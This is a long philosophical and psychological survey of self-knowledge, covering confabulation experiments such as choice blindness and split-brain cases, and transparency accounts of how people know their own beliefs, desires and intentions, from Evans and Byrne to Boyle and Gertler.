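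The results were less clear when Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 materials. The 23 participants in this second experiment reported 60 percent of the switches at the time but could identify only 43 percent afterwards. Of the switches they had not reported at the time, they later identified 29 percent. Their pupils widened even at switches they never reported, but this doesn't prove that they consciously noticed them, because a brain can register a mismatch without the person being aware of it. So politeness and puzzlement probably account for much of choice blindness, but some participants seem to have been fooled, especially when the two options were alike.

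In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues had already repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer guided the participant through a detailed recollection of how she had chosen. With this help, people did much better, detecting 80 percent of the switches. Petitmengin and colleagues concluded that people can reach their decision processes with the right method. A more modest explanation is that describing a choice carefully makes it easier to remember which face one chose. A warning alone seems to help less. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (2018), Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach found that eyewitnesses who were warned detected switches sooner but no more often.

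### The chicken shed

Some striking confabulations come from people who have had the main connection between the two halves of their brain cut to treat severe epilepsy. Each half then receives images only from the opposite side of the visual field, and usually only the left half can produce speech. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. The half of his brain that produced speech had not received the image of the snow, and when they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

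In another case, an experimenter showed the word "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and, when asked why, said he was going to get a Coke. Carruthers treats this as an error about a present intention, since the patient seems to report an intention that he inferred from finding himself standing. But the patient may have formed the intention to get a Coke once he was standing. In that case, his only mistake was thinking that this intention was why he had stood up.

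These reports come from a handful of patients, and surgeons now perform the complete operation so rarely that a large replication is hardly possible. The results are also hard to use against direct access, because someone who believes in an inner channel would not expect it to carry information across a connection that surgeons had cut. But the patients did not say they were guessing, so interpretation can at least *feel* like direct knowledge.

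### Nodding and smiling

Researchers have also given misleading cues to people with undamaged brains. Gary Wells and Richard Petty (1980) told students that they were testing headphones, and had them nod, shake their heads or keep still while listening to an editorial in favour of raising tuition fees to $750. When asked afterwards what the fees should be, students who had nodded gave an average of $646, those who had kept still $582, and those who had shaken their heads $467. A self-interpretation theorist can say that the students unwittingly treated their own head movements as signs of agreement or disagreement, as they might have treated someone else's.

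Later experiments by Pablo Briñol and Petty complicate this explanation. When the arguments were weak, nodding made people agree less. It seems to have made them more confident in whatever they were already thinking, including their objections. People may still have been interpreting their nods, but as a sign that their thoughts were correct rather than that they agreed with the speaker.

Later studies have not confirmed the result of a related experiment from 1988, in which participants found cartoons funnier when they held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, than when they held it between their lips. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with nearly 2,000 people and found no overall effect. Nicholas Coles and colleagues (2022) then tested 3,878 people in 19 countries. Participants felt slightly happier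 after copying a smiling face, but the results with the pen were inconclusive. Similar caution applies to the head-movement studies, which had far fewer participants.

Even a reliable effect would leave a difficulty. The nodding students may have come to favour higher fees, in which case their reports were true. To show that the nod misled them about their attitude, and did not simply change it, an experimenter would need some other measure of the attitude that the nod left alone. (Dissonance theory and Bem's theory present the same problem, since one says that the attitude changes and the other that people infer it.)

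### Could there be two routes?

Suppose that people usually know their current judgments directly, but interpret themselves when direct access fails or a strong cue overrides it. They would still confabulate about stockings and shovels, because experimenters deliberately choose situations with a hidden influence. If both routes felt like simply knowing, people would not notice switching between them. So confabulation shows that people sometimes interpret themselves without realising it, but not that they always do.

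Carruthers reasonably demands that defenders of a two-route theory say when each route operates. Otherwise they could attribute every correct report to the direct route and every mistake to interpretation. Wilson's concession partly meets this demand, because it predicts that people will be accurate about the causes of responses that come from conscious thought. Another possibility is that people have direct access only to what they are thinking now. Choice blindness would then be unsurprising, since people have to remember what they chose, but a misleading cue should not cause mistakes about a judgment someone is making at that moment.

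Carruthers also argued that people misidentify their own decisions. His main evidence came from two experiments, one of which used magnetic brain stimulation to bias which hand people moved. Rimkevičius (2020), in *The Interpretive-Sensory Access Theory of Self-Knowledge*, defends Carruthers's theory but accepts that these experiments may have too many flaws to support Carruthers's conclusion. Rimkevičius argues that newer studies give better evidence for a different error, in which people deny having made a decision they did make. Rimkevičius relies on choice blindness to support the claim that people think they decided one thing when they decided another, but Grassi and colleagues have since weakened that support.

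Sophie Keeling has proposed that people confabulate because they feel obliged to explain their attitudes knowledgeably, by citing good reasons. This fits the shopper who explains a choice by praising the knit. Rimkevičius objects that people also misidentify mere causes, which nobody offers as good reasons, and that a desire to meet this obligation could in any case work by influencing how people interpret themselves.

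### Autism, schizophrenia and childhood

If Carruthers's theory is right, people who find it hard to understand other people's mental states (mindreading) should also find it harder to know their own. Autistic people often have difficulty with mindreading, so researchers have tested how well they judge their own mental states.

In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading*, Nicholson, Williams and colleagues (2020), including Carruthers, compared 25 autistic and 25 non-autistic children and adolescents. The participants decided which of two patches was a lighter blue, or contained more pixels, and then said whether they were confident. In another version of the task, they instead chose a triangle to place a large bet on their answer or a circle to place a small one. The payoffs were the same, but nobody asked them about confidence. The autistic group's statements of confidence tracked their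 right and wrong answers less well than the non-autistic group's did, but the two groups' bets tracked them about equally well. Nicholson and colleagues think that a person can bet well without thinking about her own mind, because an easy decision makes the large bet feel attractive.

In a second experiment, adults did the same tasks while some of them also listened to short spoken phrases and judged what the speaker was feeling. On a standard measure of how well people distinguish their correct answers from their mistakes, statements of confidence averaged 1.76 without the extra task and 1.13 with it, while bets averaged 1.38 and 1.33. When new participants judged the speaker's sex instead of feelings, their confidence was not significantly less accurate than that of people with no extra task. This pattern is consistent with the idea that judging one's own confidence draws on the same resources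 as judging another person's feelings.

But Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between emotion words may simply be harder than telling a man's voice from a woman's. The statistical evidence for a difference between these two tasks was also weak. When both groups heard normally spoken sentences, the results were only about 1.4 times as likely if there was a difference as if there was none.

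The wider evidence on autism is mixed. *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) pooled 17 studies of 412 autistic and 453 non-autistic people. It found that metacognitive accuracy was moderately lower in autistic people overall, but only slightly lower among adults, and the results varied considerably between studies. *Facing up to others' emotions*, a study of 63 autistic and 67 non-autistic adults, found no deficit in how well autistic people judged their own success at recognising emotions in faces. Carruthers could explain the better results in adults if their mindreading also improves, or if they learn other ways to understand both their own minds and other people's. If they still have trouble with other people's minds but not with their own, that counts against the view that a single faculty handles both.

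The betting results are also mixed. Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson (2019), in *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is*, found that autistic adults bet on their own answers as accurately as other adults, though more slowly. But students with more autistic traits bet less accurately, which is unexpected if betting involves no judgment about oneself.

All these experiments also concern people's confidence in an answer they have just given. How easily they reached the answer is a useful cue to whether it is right, and people often rely on it. Someone could therefore accept that people interpret cues to judge their own confidence and still think that people know directly what they believe or intend.

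Some people with schizophrenia have *passivity symptoms*, in which they feel that an outside force is moving their bodies or putting thoughts into their heads. Nichols and Stich suggested that these patients may show the opposite dissociation, with damaged self-monitoring but working mindreading. According to Rimkevičius, Carruthers instead attributes the symptoms to a fault in a simpler mechanism that compares the expected feedback from a movement with the actual feedback. This mechanism does not represent mental states, so a fault in it would not separate self-knowledge from mindreading. Martin Rouy and colleagues (2021) pooled 43 studies of how well people with schizophrenia judge their own accuracy and found a deficit, but it was much smaller in the studies that controlled for performance on the underlying task. Neither finding shows whether patients with passivity symptoms can detect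 their own beliefs.

One unusual patient denied intending the inappropriate movements of his left hand but said he did intend the equally inappropriate movements of his right. Rimkevičius accepts that Carruthers has trouble explaining why a single faculty would treat the two hands differently, but thinks that theories with a separate introspective mechanism would have the same problem.

The evidence that children understand their own minds before other people's is modest. Sobel found that young three-year-olds had a small advantage when judging their own earlier beliefs rather than someone else's. Nichols and Stich also pointed to experiments in which children seemed to know what they themselves knew, or were pretending, before they could say the same of others. Carruthers objects that the children could often remember what they had seen but had to work out what someone else had seen. Louise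 Goupil and Sid Kouider (2016) measured how long infants of 12 and 18 months kept searching after making a choice, and found that they behave differently when they are unsure. That need not mean that they *know* they are unsure, since people can also bet well without thinking about how confident they are. Carruthers also holds that infants understand other people's false beliefs at about this age, but researchers have had trouble repeating some of the experiments that suggested it.

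### What people expect to know about themselves

Psychologists often present confabulation as contradicting common sense, and Carruthers thinks that people everywhere assume their own minds are transparent to them. In a pilot study by Clark Barrett, Shuar people in Ecuador said that someone called Mary could not be deciding to go to the well without knowing it. Kozuch and Nichols tested Carruthers's claim in five experiments, mostly with students at the University of Arizona.

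They first asked 32 students whether someone who was paying close attention could fail to know *that* he was deciding something, thinking about something, feeling happy or having an urge. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement), the average was 4.09, close to neutral. The average rose to 5.34 when the students were asked whether he could fail to know *why*. They evidently accepted that people may not know the causes of their mental states.

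They were more optimistic about decisions. In the second experiment, 99 students agreed more strongly that they could usually see what led them to a decision (5.47) than what led them to an urge (4.69). In the third, students read about either the pill experiment or the detergent experiment, without learning what the original participants had said. They expected people to be aware of blaming the pill (5.23) but not of the link between "ocean-moon" and "Tide" (3.19). Half of the 90 students were left out because they had not understood the description.

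Kozuch and Nichols suspected that people expect to notice an influence when it looks like a *reason*. They told 98 people online about players in a game who gave away more money when a webcam sat on top of the computer screen, or when a drawing of an eye appeared at the top of it. On a scale from 1 to 6, people were more inclined to think the players knew about the webcam's influence (3.91) than about the eye's (2.71). In the last experiment, 68 percent of students expected that they would already know they were going to flex their wrist by the time the relevant part of the brain became active, but only 19 percent expected to know this early that they were going to recoil from a picture of a spider.

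So these participants expected to know why they had decided something, but did not assume that everything in their minds was open to them. Most were Western students who may have heard of Freud, and the Shuar pilot used a different question, so the results don't settle whether the stronger assumption is universal. They do suggest why the shoppers' answers seem surprising, since people expect to have reasons for choosing stockings.

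Kozuch and Nichols doubt that this expectation has to be innate. They compare it to the *illusion of explanatory depth*, which Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found when they asked people how well they understood zips, locks and flush toilets. People rated their understanding highly, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain in detail how these things worked. Their ratings did not drop in this way for procedures such as baking cookies. Rozenblit and Keil thought that visible parts make people feel they understand a mechanism when they have merely seen it. Similarly, a person who remembers the thoughts that came before a decision may feel that she understands how she reached it. She also rarely finds out that she was wrong, since usually nobody tells her that all the stockings were the same.

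## How the transparency procedure works

A person can often answer a question about what she believes without considering herself. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed this out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), using the question "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" He said he would answer it by attending to the same things he would consider if asked "Will there be a third world war?" He might think about armies and alliances, and if he concluded that a war was coming, he would reply that he thought so. He would not need to remember his past remarks, listen to his inner speech or notice whether he felt alarmed.

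Most people recognise this procedure when they hear it described, but it is hard to see why it should work. Barnett points out in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief* that the fact that it will rain is poor evidence that a particular person believes it will, unless she is a superb forecaster. Richard Moran, quoted in *The Puzzle of Transparency*, raises the same worry by asking what right he has to think that the reasons for expecting rain, which are about the weather, have anything to do with the question of what he believes, which is about him.

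Barnett also warns against relying too much on Evans's example. A stranger who asks "Do you know how to get to Washington Square Park?" wants directions, not a report on what someone knows. Similarly, Evans's questioner may want to talk about the war. But a pollster wants to know only what people think, and someone answering one would probably still start by thinking about the war.

### Byrne's rule

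According to Byrne (2011), in *Transparency, Belief, Intention*, the person makes an inference from a fact about the world to a fact about her own mind. Byrne takes the pattern from André Gallois, who called it the *doxastic schema* ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"):

$$\frac{p}{\text{I believe that } p}$$

By ordinary standards, the inference from "p" to "I believe that p" is a terrible argument, since the premise neither entails the conclusion nor makes it likely. In *Knowing What I Want*, Byrne restates it as a rule called BEL: "If p, believe that you believe that p." He compares it with a rule about the weather, "If the clouds are dark grey, believe that it will rain soon." A person *follows* a rule if she recognises that its condition holds and forms the belief for that reason. She *tries to follow* it if she forms the belief because she thinks the condition holds, whether or not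 it does. Someone who mistakes smoke for dark cloud tries to follow the weather rule, and may easily form a false belief about rain.

BEL does not have this weakness. In Byrne's example, Jim is sitting in his office when his colleague Pam comes in with a wet umbrella. He concludes that it is raining, although the rain stopped an hour ago. If he now uses BEL, the steps are as follows:

1. Jim believes, falsely, that it is raining.
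2. From the premise "it is raining", he infers "I believe that it is raining."
3. Nobody can infer a conclusion from a premise, in the sense of coming to believe the one because of the other, without believing the premise.
4. So Jim does believe that it is raining, and his conclusion about himself is true.

Byrne calls BEL *strongly self-verifying* because even someone who only tries to follow it gets a true belief about herself, however bad her reasons for the premise are. A man who believes he will meet a beautiful stranger because a fortune-teller said so can still use BEL to learn that he believes it. The one exception is a belief that disappears between the premise and the conclusion, which Byrne ignores because the inference is so short.

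The rule "If p, believe that you *know* that p" is not as good. Jim would conclude that he knows it is raining, but he doesn't, because it isn't raining. He also can't use a version of BEL for Pam, "If p, believe that Pam believes that p." He has a coin in his pocket, but Pam probably has no opinion about that. Step 3 ensures that Jim believes the premise, because he is the one drawing the inference.

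Byrne can therefore explain both kinds of privileged access. Self-ascriptions of belief are secure because BEL is strongly self-verifying, and the method is exclusively first-personal because it fails when applied to other people's beliefs. The method requires no inner scanner, only the ability to reason, which people need anyway to learn about the world.

However, a true belief is not always knowledge. Byrne adds that beliefs formed with BEL are *safe*, meaning that they could not easily have been false, but he accepts that safety isn't enough for knowledge either. He argues instead that people already seem to find out about their beliefs in this way, so we should assume that it gives them knowledge until someone shows that it doesn't. The guarantee also covers only the belief that Jim is using as a premise, not whether he had that belief before he considered the question.

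### Objections to the inference

Boyle (2011) argued in *Transparent Self-Knowledge* that the inferential approach faces a basic difficulty, and in a passage that Barnett quotes, he calls the inference "mad". Boyle thinks that a person who makes a real inference takes her premise to support her conclusion, and can go back to that premise when she wonders why she holds the conclusion. But suppose Jim asks himself why he thinks he believes that it is raining. He can see that "Because it is raining" is no answer, since rain doesn't show anything about his beliefs. "Because I have accepted that it is raining" would be relevant, but to say this he must already know something about his own mind, which is what the inference was meant to explain. Edward Mark, in *Looking Without to See Within* (Blog of the APA, 2025), presents this as a dilemma in which Byrne's account either is circular or attributes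 a "mad" inference to people.

Barnett, who also rejects Byrne's account, thinks Byrne has a reply. A student's belief that she has hands is still justified even though a bad philosophical theory has persuaded her that she has no good reason for it. So justification can't depend on whether people actually endorse their reasons on reflection. At most it depends on whether they would endorse them if they were free of mistaken theories. Byrne can say that "a reason for a belief must be evidence for it" is such a theory, and that without it Jim would be content with "because it is raining". But this reply works only if a reason need not be evidence, and Barnett has other arguments against that.

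One of them also appears in Valaris's *Transparency as Inference*. People can usually make the same inferences from something they merely suppose as from something they believe. Mary supposes that creationism is true. It would follow that life appeared about 6,000 years ago, which she knows is false, so she concludes that creationism is false. Fred makes the same supposition and applies the doxastic schema, which gives him "I believe that creationism is true." He knows he doesn't believe this, so he too concludes that creationism is false. Fred's reasoning is absurd, even though Mary reached the same conclusion by reasoning well.

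The point extends beyond strict logic. Hikers who suppose that they might get lost can infer that they would need extra water. Valaris explains that someone making an inference is concerned with whether the premise is true, not with her own attitude towards it, so she should be able to make the same inference when she only supposes the premise. Since Fred can't do this with the doxastic schema, Valaris concludes that people do not base their self-ascriptions on the fact that p.

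Byrne had compared the schema to a rule in modal logic, the logic of necessity and possibility. The rule allows a logician to write "necessarily p" if she has proved p, but not if she has only supposed it. Valaris replies that in systems of logic that permit suppositions, the rule needs a stronger premise, roughly that p is a theorem, and a logician can suppose that p is a theorem. By analogy, Jim's premise would have to be that he believes it is raining, and the account would be circular again.

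Barnett shows that if the schema worked under suppositions, anyone could accept "If the number of stars is even, then I believe that it is even". She could do the same for every other proposition, and so would have to regard herself as omniscient.

He also considers degrees of confidence. Suppose Jim is 60 percent confident that it will rain tomorrow, and that rain would be a good reason to expect the organisers to cancel a tennis match. He should then be roughly 60 percent confident that they will cancel it. But he should not be 60 percent confident that he *believes* it will rain. He can be almost certain that he doesn't, because he hasn't made up his mind. Later evidence also affects the two conclusions differently. If Jim believes on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, and the forecast then improves, he will stop thinking that the match is off but will still think that on Monday he believed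 it would rain.

These objections are compatible with the step from "it is raining" to "I believe that it is raining" being reliable. Barnett accepts that it is, since nobody can take it without believing the premise. But the objections suggest that the step differs from ordinary inference in several ways. Byrne could call it an unusual kind of inference, but it would then be less clear that people need only their ordinary ability to reason to know their own beliefs.

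### Explanations that do without it

Jordi Fernández avoids these objections by denying that the person reasons from the fact that p. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thinks that a single state can be the basis for two beliefs. When Jim looks out of the window and seems to see snow falling, this experience leads him to believe both that it is snowing and that he believes it is snowing. Fernández calls this the *bypass model*, because the second belief bypasses the first and rests directly on the first belief's grounds.

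He thinks the self-ascription will seem reasonable to Jim, who can say that he seems to see snow. It is also reliable, because people who seem to see snow usually believe that it is snowing. But Byrne's procedure is more reliable. If Jim knew that a film crew next door was using a snow machine, he could have the experience without the belief, and a self-ascription based on the experience alone would be false. Jim would need to take the snow machine into account twice, first in judging whether it is snowing and again in judging whether he believes that it is.

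Moran gives a different kind of answer, based on what rational agents are entitled to assume. He distinguishes *theoretical* questions, which people answer by discovering something, from *deliberative* ones, which they answer by deciding. The Blog of the APA illustrates this with the question "What will I have for dinner?" A guest at a dinner party has to find out what the host is cooking, while a customer in a restaurant makes a choice. Moran thinks that "Do I believe that there will be a war?" is normally like the customer's question, because a person settles what she believes by settling what is true. (He treats a belief that someone can discover only as an observer of herself, in therapy for example, as a departure from the normal case.)

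Moran then argues that rational thought would be impossible if people had no right to assume that their reasons shape their beliefs. Weighing the evidence that there will be a war would be pointless if the conclusion had no bearing on what one believed. He concludes that people do have this right, and that it entitles them to find out whether they believe something by considering the reasons for it.

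Byrne objects that people often know what they believe without any deliberation. Someone can say that she believes Barack Obama was born in Hawaii simply by recalling that he was. Golob, in *Self-Knowledge, Transparency and Self-Authorship*, defends Moran on this point. A person need not reason at length, since she may see at once that there is only one thing to think. But Golob also objects that Moran explains how a person reaches a verdict about the war, but not how she gets from there to a thought about *herself*. And a person may be entitled to assume that her beliefs follow her reasons even when they do not. Kate may be entitled to assume this about her mother and still be wrong. Moran and Byrne still disagree, and Byrne responds to Moran's latest criticisms in *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson* (2026).

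In *Transparency and Reflection* (2024), Boyle tries to close the gap that Golob describes by arguing that a conscious belief already includes a tacit awareness of itself. When someone concludes that there will be a war, she treats the question as closed, which she would not do if she were only supposing that there will be one. Boyle thinks she must be aware of this difference, or the question would still be open for her. Following Jean-Paul Sartre, he calls this awareness *nonpositional*, meaning that she is thinking only about the war, not about her belief. To know that she believes war is coming, she just has to reflect and make her tacit awareness explicit. On this account, the step is reasonable because it starts from that awareness and not from a fact about the world alone.

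In *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*, Byrne (2025) compares mental states to panes of glass. On his own view, the glass is so clear that people cannot see it, whereas on Boyle's view, people are dimly aware of it while looking through it. Byrne doubts that Boyle has shown that this awareness exists. A belief about the war does affect a person differently from a supposition, since she may act on the belief and stop looking for evidence. But this shows only that the belief has a distinctive role, not that she is aware of having it. She may well have the potential to become aware of it, but that potential is not itself a kind of awareness.

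Boyle himself raises a further difficulty. The tacit awareness has to be rich enough to justify the self-ascription, but if it is too rich, the person already knows what she believes and has no need to reflect. Golob similarly doubts that being aware that one has settled a question differs enough from being aware that one believes the answer. In *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Roessler asks whether someone could have the awareness without having the concept of belief, as Boyle thinks she could. However, Boyle is not mainly trying to explain how self-ascriptions are justified. Introducing a symposium on his book, he writes that calling it a book about self-knowledge would be true but misleading.

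Other philosophers have looked for a position between Byrne's bare fact and Boyle's built-in awareness. Valaris suggests that believing something includes a disposition to believe that one believes it, and that judging it to be true sets off this disposition. Jim's ground is then his judgment that it is raining, not the rain. In *Transparency and Doxastic Self-Knowledge*, Gwynne (2019) thinks that judging is something people do, and that doing it feels a certain way. Jim can therefore start from the premise "I judge that it is raining" and sensibly infer that he believes it. Daniel Stoljar thinks that being rational partly consists in following a principle that, given certain further conditions, someone in a conscious state will believe that she is in it. He counts a belief as conscious when the person attends to what it is about, so a rational person who believes that there will be a war,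 and thinks about whether there will be one, will come to believe that she believes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that accounts like Stoljar's depend on demanding ideas of rationality and unusual definitions of words such as "conscious".

Gwynne's and Valaris's proposals both make better sense of Jim's answer than Byrne's does, because a judgment is clearly relevant to what someone believes. But under both, the procedure no longer depends only on looking at the world. Gwynne's requires Jim to be aware of judging, and Carruthers would say that Jim could recognise his judgment only by interpreting it.

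### From what is desirable to what one wants

We can easily see which question about the world goes with "Do I believe that p?", but the one that goes with "Do I want to go out?" is harder to identify, and Nichols and Stich think there isn't one. Byrne thinks there must be. He argues that if people knew their beliefs and desires in completely different ways, we would expect to find someone who had lost only one of these abilities, and nobody seems to have found such a person.

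In his example, a friend asks whether he wants to go to the Indian restaurant across the street or the sushi bar across town, and he thinks about the food, the décor and the journey, not about his own mind. This suggests the rule "If doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it", but the rule fails in two ways. He may also want to go to the sushi bar, although it is only second best. And the Indian restaurant may be the best option only because refusing would offend a tedious friend, in which case he will go without wanting to.

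Byrne therefore replaces "best" with "desirable", meaning that the option has qualities that make people want it, such as being pleasant. His revised rule, DES, is "If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it." The sushi bar counts as desirable even though it isn't the best option, while the evening with the tedious friend is best but not desirable. Byrne argues that the rule isn't circular because people usually judge whether something is desirable by considering its features, not by checking whether they want it.

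However, people do not always want what they find desirable. Byrne imagines lying miserable on a sofa on a sunny day. He knows that a bike ride by the river would be enjoyable and cheer him up. His bicycle is ready and he sees nothing good about staying where he is, but he does not want to go. If he applied DES, he would wrongly conclude that he does. So DES is not self-verifying in the way that BEL is. Byrne calls it *practically* self-verifying, because people usually want what they think desirable.

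He also has to explain why the man on the sofa doesn't make this mistake. He proposes that people set DES aside when they believe that they intend to do something else, that they can't do both, and that the other thing is neither desirable nor better overall. The man knows that he intends to stay on the sofa and that staying there has no merit, so he asks himself why he would still be lying there if he wanted to go cycling.

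This question is sensible, but it is about himself. He is working out what he wants from what he is doing, much as Bem's man does with brown bread. So when what someone finds desirable differs from what they want, Byrne's account relies on something close to self-interpretation. Lawlor's Katherine would need it too, since she could decide that having a second child would be good and still not know whether she wants one.

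Other philosophers have doubted that Byrne's account works for desire. Baker reports in *Why Transparency Undermines Economy* that Lauren Ashwell argued it succeeds only if Byrne adds assumptions that make it no longer simple. Webber (2016) similarly argues that Moran's deliberative model can cover desires only if people already have some other way of knowing them. Roche (2023), in *Introspection, transparency, and desire*, starts from Byrne's work and defends a transparency theory of desire against such objections. Cortés Bau, by contrast, argues that neither Byrne's rule nor Fernández's bypass model works for desires, and that transparency can at best apply to some of them.

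### From what one will do to what one intends

For intention, Byrne again rejects a rule about the best option, because someone making a drink may think it makes no difference whether she pours the vodka or the orange juice first and still know that she intends to start with the vodka. He proposes instead that people infer "I intend to do it" from "I will do it."

People expect to do many things that they don't intend to do, so inferring an intention from a belief about what one will do can go wrong. A student who has skipped the lectures may think "I am going to fail this exam" without intending to fail. A runner may know that a marathon will wear down her shoes without intending to wear them down. Byrne points out that both have evidence for their predictions, since the student knows that she is badly prepared and the runner knows what running does to shoes. When someone has just decided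 to go to a party, her belief that she will go does not rest on evidence of this kind. Byrne therefore suggests that people do not make the inference if they think that their belief about what they will do rests on good evidence.

This would help Kate on the train, when the words "I'll ask my aunt" go through her head. If she believes she will ask her aunt only because she always ends up doing so, the words express a prediction. If her belief doesn't rest on any such evidence, she can conclude that she intends to ask.

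But she then has to judge correctly what her belief rests on, and the experiments with stockings and detergent suggest that people are often bad at judging what causes their responses. There are also beliefs about the future that rest on no good evidence and have nothing to do with intention. A shy man may be convinced that he will embarrass himself at a party, and admit that he has no good reason to think so. Byrne's condition would not stop him from concluding that he intends to embarrass himself. Byrne describes the condition as a first attempt, so he could add other conditions.

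Boyle objects that "I will" is not a neutral statement about the future. Someone who has decided to go shopping thinks of the trip as something she has settled, and according to Boyle she is already tacitly aware of her intention when she thinks "I will go." Byrne replies that her decision does affect how she uses the thought. For example, she will look up the bus times instead of asking how likely she is to go. But he argues that she could do this without being aware that she has an intention. Baker thinks that extending the procedure to intention undermines Byrne's claim to need only ordinary reasoning. Kate's case supports that suspicion, since she has to tell a decision from a prediction before she can use the rule.

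## Whether transparency can reveal standing and unconscious beliefs

Byrne's rule BEL guarantees a true answer only about the belief someone is using as a premise at that moment. People use very few of their beliefs this way at any one time, and when a doctor or a pollster asks what they believe, the question is usually about an opinion they already have. Suppose, as before, that Kate really does distrust her mother, unlike the Kate of the original story. If she had considered before therapy whether her mother was trustworthy, she would have concluded that her mother was, and then wrongly said that she trusted her.

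In *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, Gertler (2011) argues that transparency does not explain people's privileged access to any of their beliefs. She considers present judgments, beliefs people have never thought about, and ordinary stored beliefs, including some that conflict with the evidence. She leaves open which of these count as beliefs, since she thinks transparency fails for all of them.

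### Judgments and wiggling toes

Suppose a friend phones Jim at his office and asks whether he believes it is raining. Jim has been working with the blinds down and has no opinion. He raises the blind, sees rain, and says "Yes, I believe it is." His answer is true when he gives it, but he did not yet have the belief when his friend asked.

Gertler compares BEL to a rule she calls WIG: "If you're wiggling your toes, believe that your toes are now wiggling." To follow it, a person tries to wiggle her toes and, if she succeeds, believes that they are wiggling. She will be right every time, but she can't use the rule to find out whether her toes were wiggling before she tried. Gertler admits the analogy is imperfect, but she thinks judging, like wiggling one's toes, is something a person does. Someone who follows BEL may therefore create the belief she then ascribes to herself.

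For this reason, Gertler thinks a theory of self-knowledge has to explain two patterns besides security and a first-person method. People who lack a belief don't normally ascribe it to themselves just after wondering whether they have it, and people who have a belief can normally discover that they do. Jim breaks the first pattern. He also can't use BEL to learn that he has no opinion about the rain, because looking out of the window gives him one. Fernández's bypass model has the same problem, since the sight of the rain gives Jim the belief along with the self-ascription.

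Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, explain the difficulty by distinguishing two meanings of "Do I believe that p?" It can mean "Do I *already* believe it?" or "Do I believe it *now*, as I answer?" They compare the question "Do you intend to vote in the next election?" A person can truthfully say yes by making up her mind on the spot if the question is about her intention as she answers, but not if it is about what she intended before anyone asked. García Rodríguez, in *Expression and the transparency of belief*, draws a similar distinction and adds that "I believe that p" isn't a self-ascription when it answers a request to make up one's mind. On this view, Jim's answer might amount to little more than "Yes, it's raining."

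The analogy with toes is weaker when the person already has an opinion. Trying to wiggle one's toes makes them wiggle whatever they were doing before, but someone who already believes that it is raining can think about the weather without forming a new belief. *El autoconocimiento de las creencias* (Vidal, 2019) attributes a reply of this kind to Byrne (2018). If a woman already has a conscious belief that there won't be a third world war, she can apply BEL to it without weighing any evidence. If she later reconsiders and decides that a war is coming, she has changed her mind, and she can then use BEL to learn what her new belief is. Byrne thus separates using BEL from deliberating. But the woman may still need to know whether she has just used BEL or deliberated. Jim can easily tell that he formed a new belief, because he had to raise the blind, but someone who thinks about a war while sitting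 in a chair may not be able to tell.

Other passing thoughts cause a different problem for transparency. Cassam (2011), in *Knowing What You Believe*, discusses a passenger who finds herself thinking "the plane is going to crash" as it speeds down the runway, although she knows there is no reason to expect this. If she considered whether the plane will crash, she would answer no and not discover what she had been thinking. Cassam suggests she knows what she was thinking because she is aware of saying the words to herself. This isn't an objection to Moran, who applies transparency only to standing attitudes such as beliefs and intentions.

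### Bicycles on the moon

Most adults would say they believe that there are no bicycles on the moon, though few have ever thought about it. Gertler calls this an *implicit dispositional belief*, meaning that the person has never considered the question but would quickly agree if she did, without needing new evidence. Jim could easily have come to believe that it was raining, but he needed the evidence he got by raising the blind, so until then he didn't believe it, even implicitly.

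At first, transparency seems to work well here. The person thinks about the moon, remembers that nobody lives there, and reasons that astronauts would hardly have taken bicycles somewhere gravity is too weak for cycling. She may do this too fast to notice any reasoning. She then correctly says that she believes there are no bicycles there. She was already disposed to give this answer, so she has not created the state she reports.

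However, she must use only information that she already has. If she looks up a list of what astronauts left behind, her answer may tell her only what she believes after reading it. Gertler compares her to a diner facing a mirrored wall. A companion asks whether she can see in the mirror who is at the table behind her. The diner is interested in someone behind her, but she has to keep looking forward, because turning round would not tell her what she can see in the mirror. Similarly, someone asked about the moon is thinking about the moon, but she has to consult what is already in her mind, which Gertler counts as looking inward.

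If Gertler is right, Evans's description is wrong, because he said he would use whatever procedure he has for answering the question about the world, and for questions about rain that procedure includes looking out of the window. Byrne's account also faces a problem. He wants BEL to be *neutral*, meaning that its condition does not refer to the person's own mental states. Otherwise, people would need self-knowledge to use the rule meant to provide it. Gertler argues that a version of BEL restricted to evidence one already has would not be neutral, because the person would have to distinguish this evidence from new information.

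Gertler seems right about Evans's wording, but the argument against Byrne is less convincing. A person can obey the restriction without thinking about her own mind, by staying in her chair and answering. She draws on her memory, which Gertler counts as "internal", but what she remembers is about gravity and astronauts. Gertler accepts that the person need not think of this information *as* her own evidence. The restriction does require self-knowledge if she wants to know that she held the belief before the question came up, because she must then know that she hasn't just learned the answer. Gertler thinks this would be true even of a perfectly rational person, who might have had no opinion beforehand. Only an omniscient being that knew it was omniscient could discover its beliefs just by looking at the world.

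Even with the restriction, a person may be unable to tell whether she has revealed an old belief or formed a new one, as with the belief that there are fewer than four hundred planets. Gertler accepts that the difference is probably a matter of degree.

### Copenhagen

Gertler's example of an ordinary stored belief is that Copenhagen is the capital of Denmark. A person has accepted this, stored it in memory and can readily recall it, which Gertler takes to be roughly enough for believing it. When asked whether she believes it, the person thinks about Denmark, remembers that Copenhagen is the capital, and says yes. She doesn't need to remember where she learned it. Gertler agrees that this looks like a straightforward use of BEL, but she still thinks the person has to consult her memory rather than an atlas.

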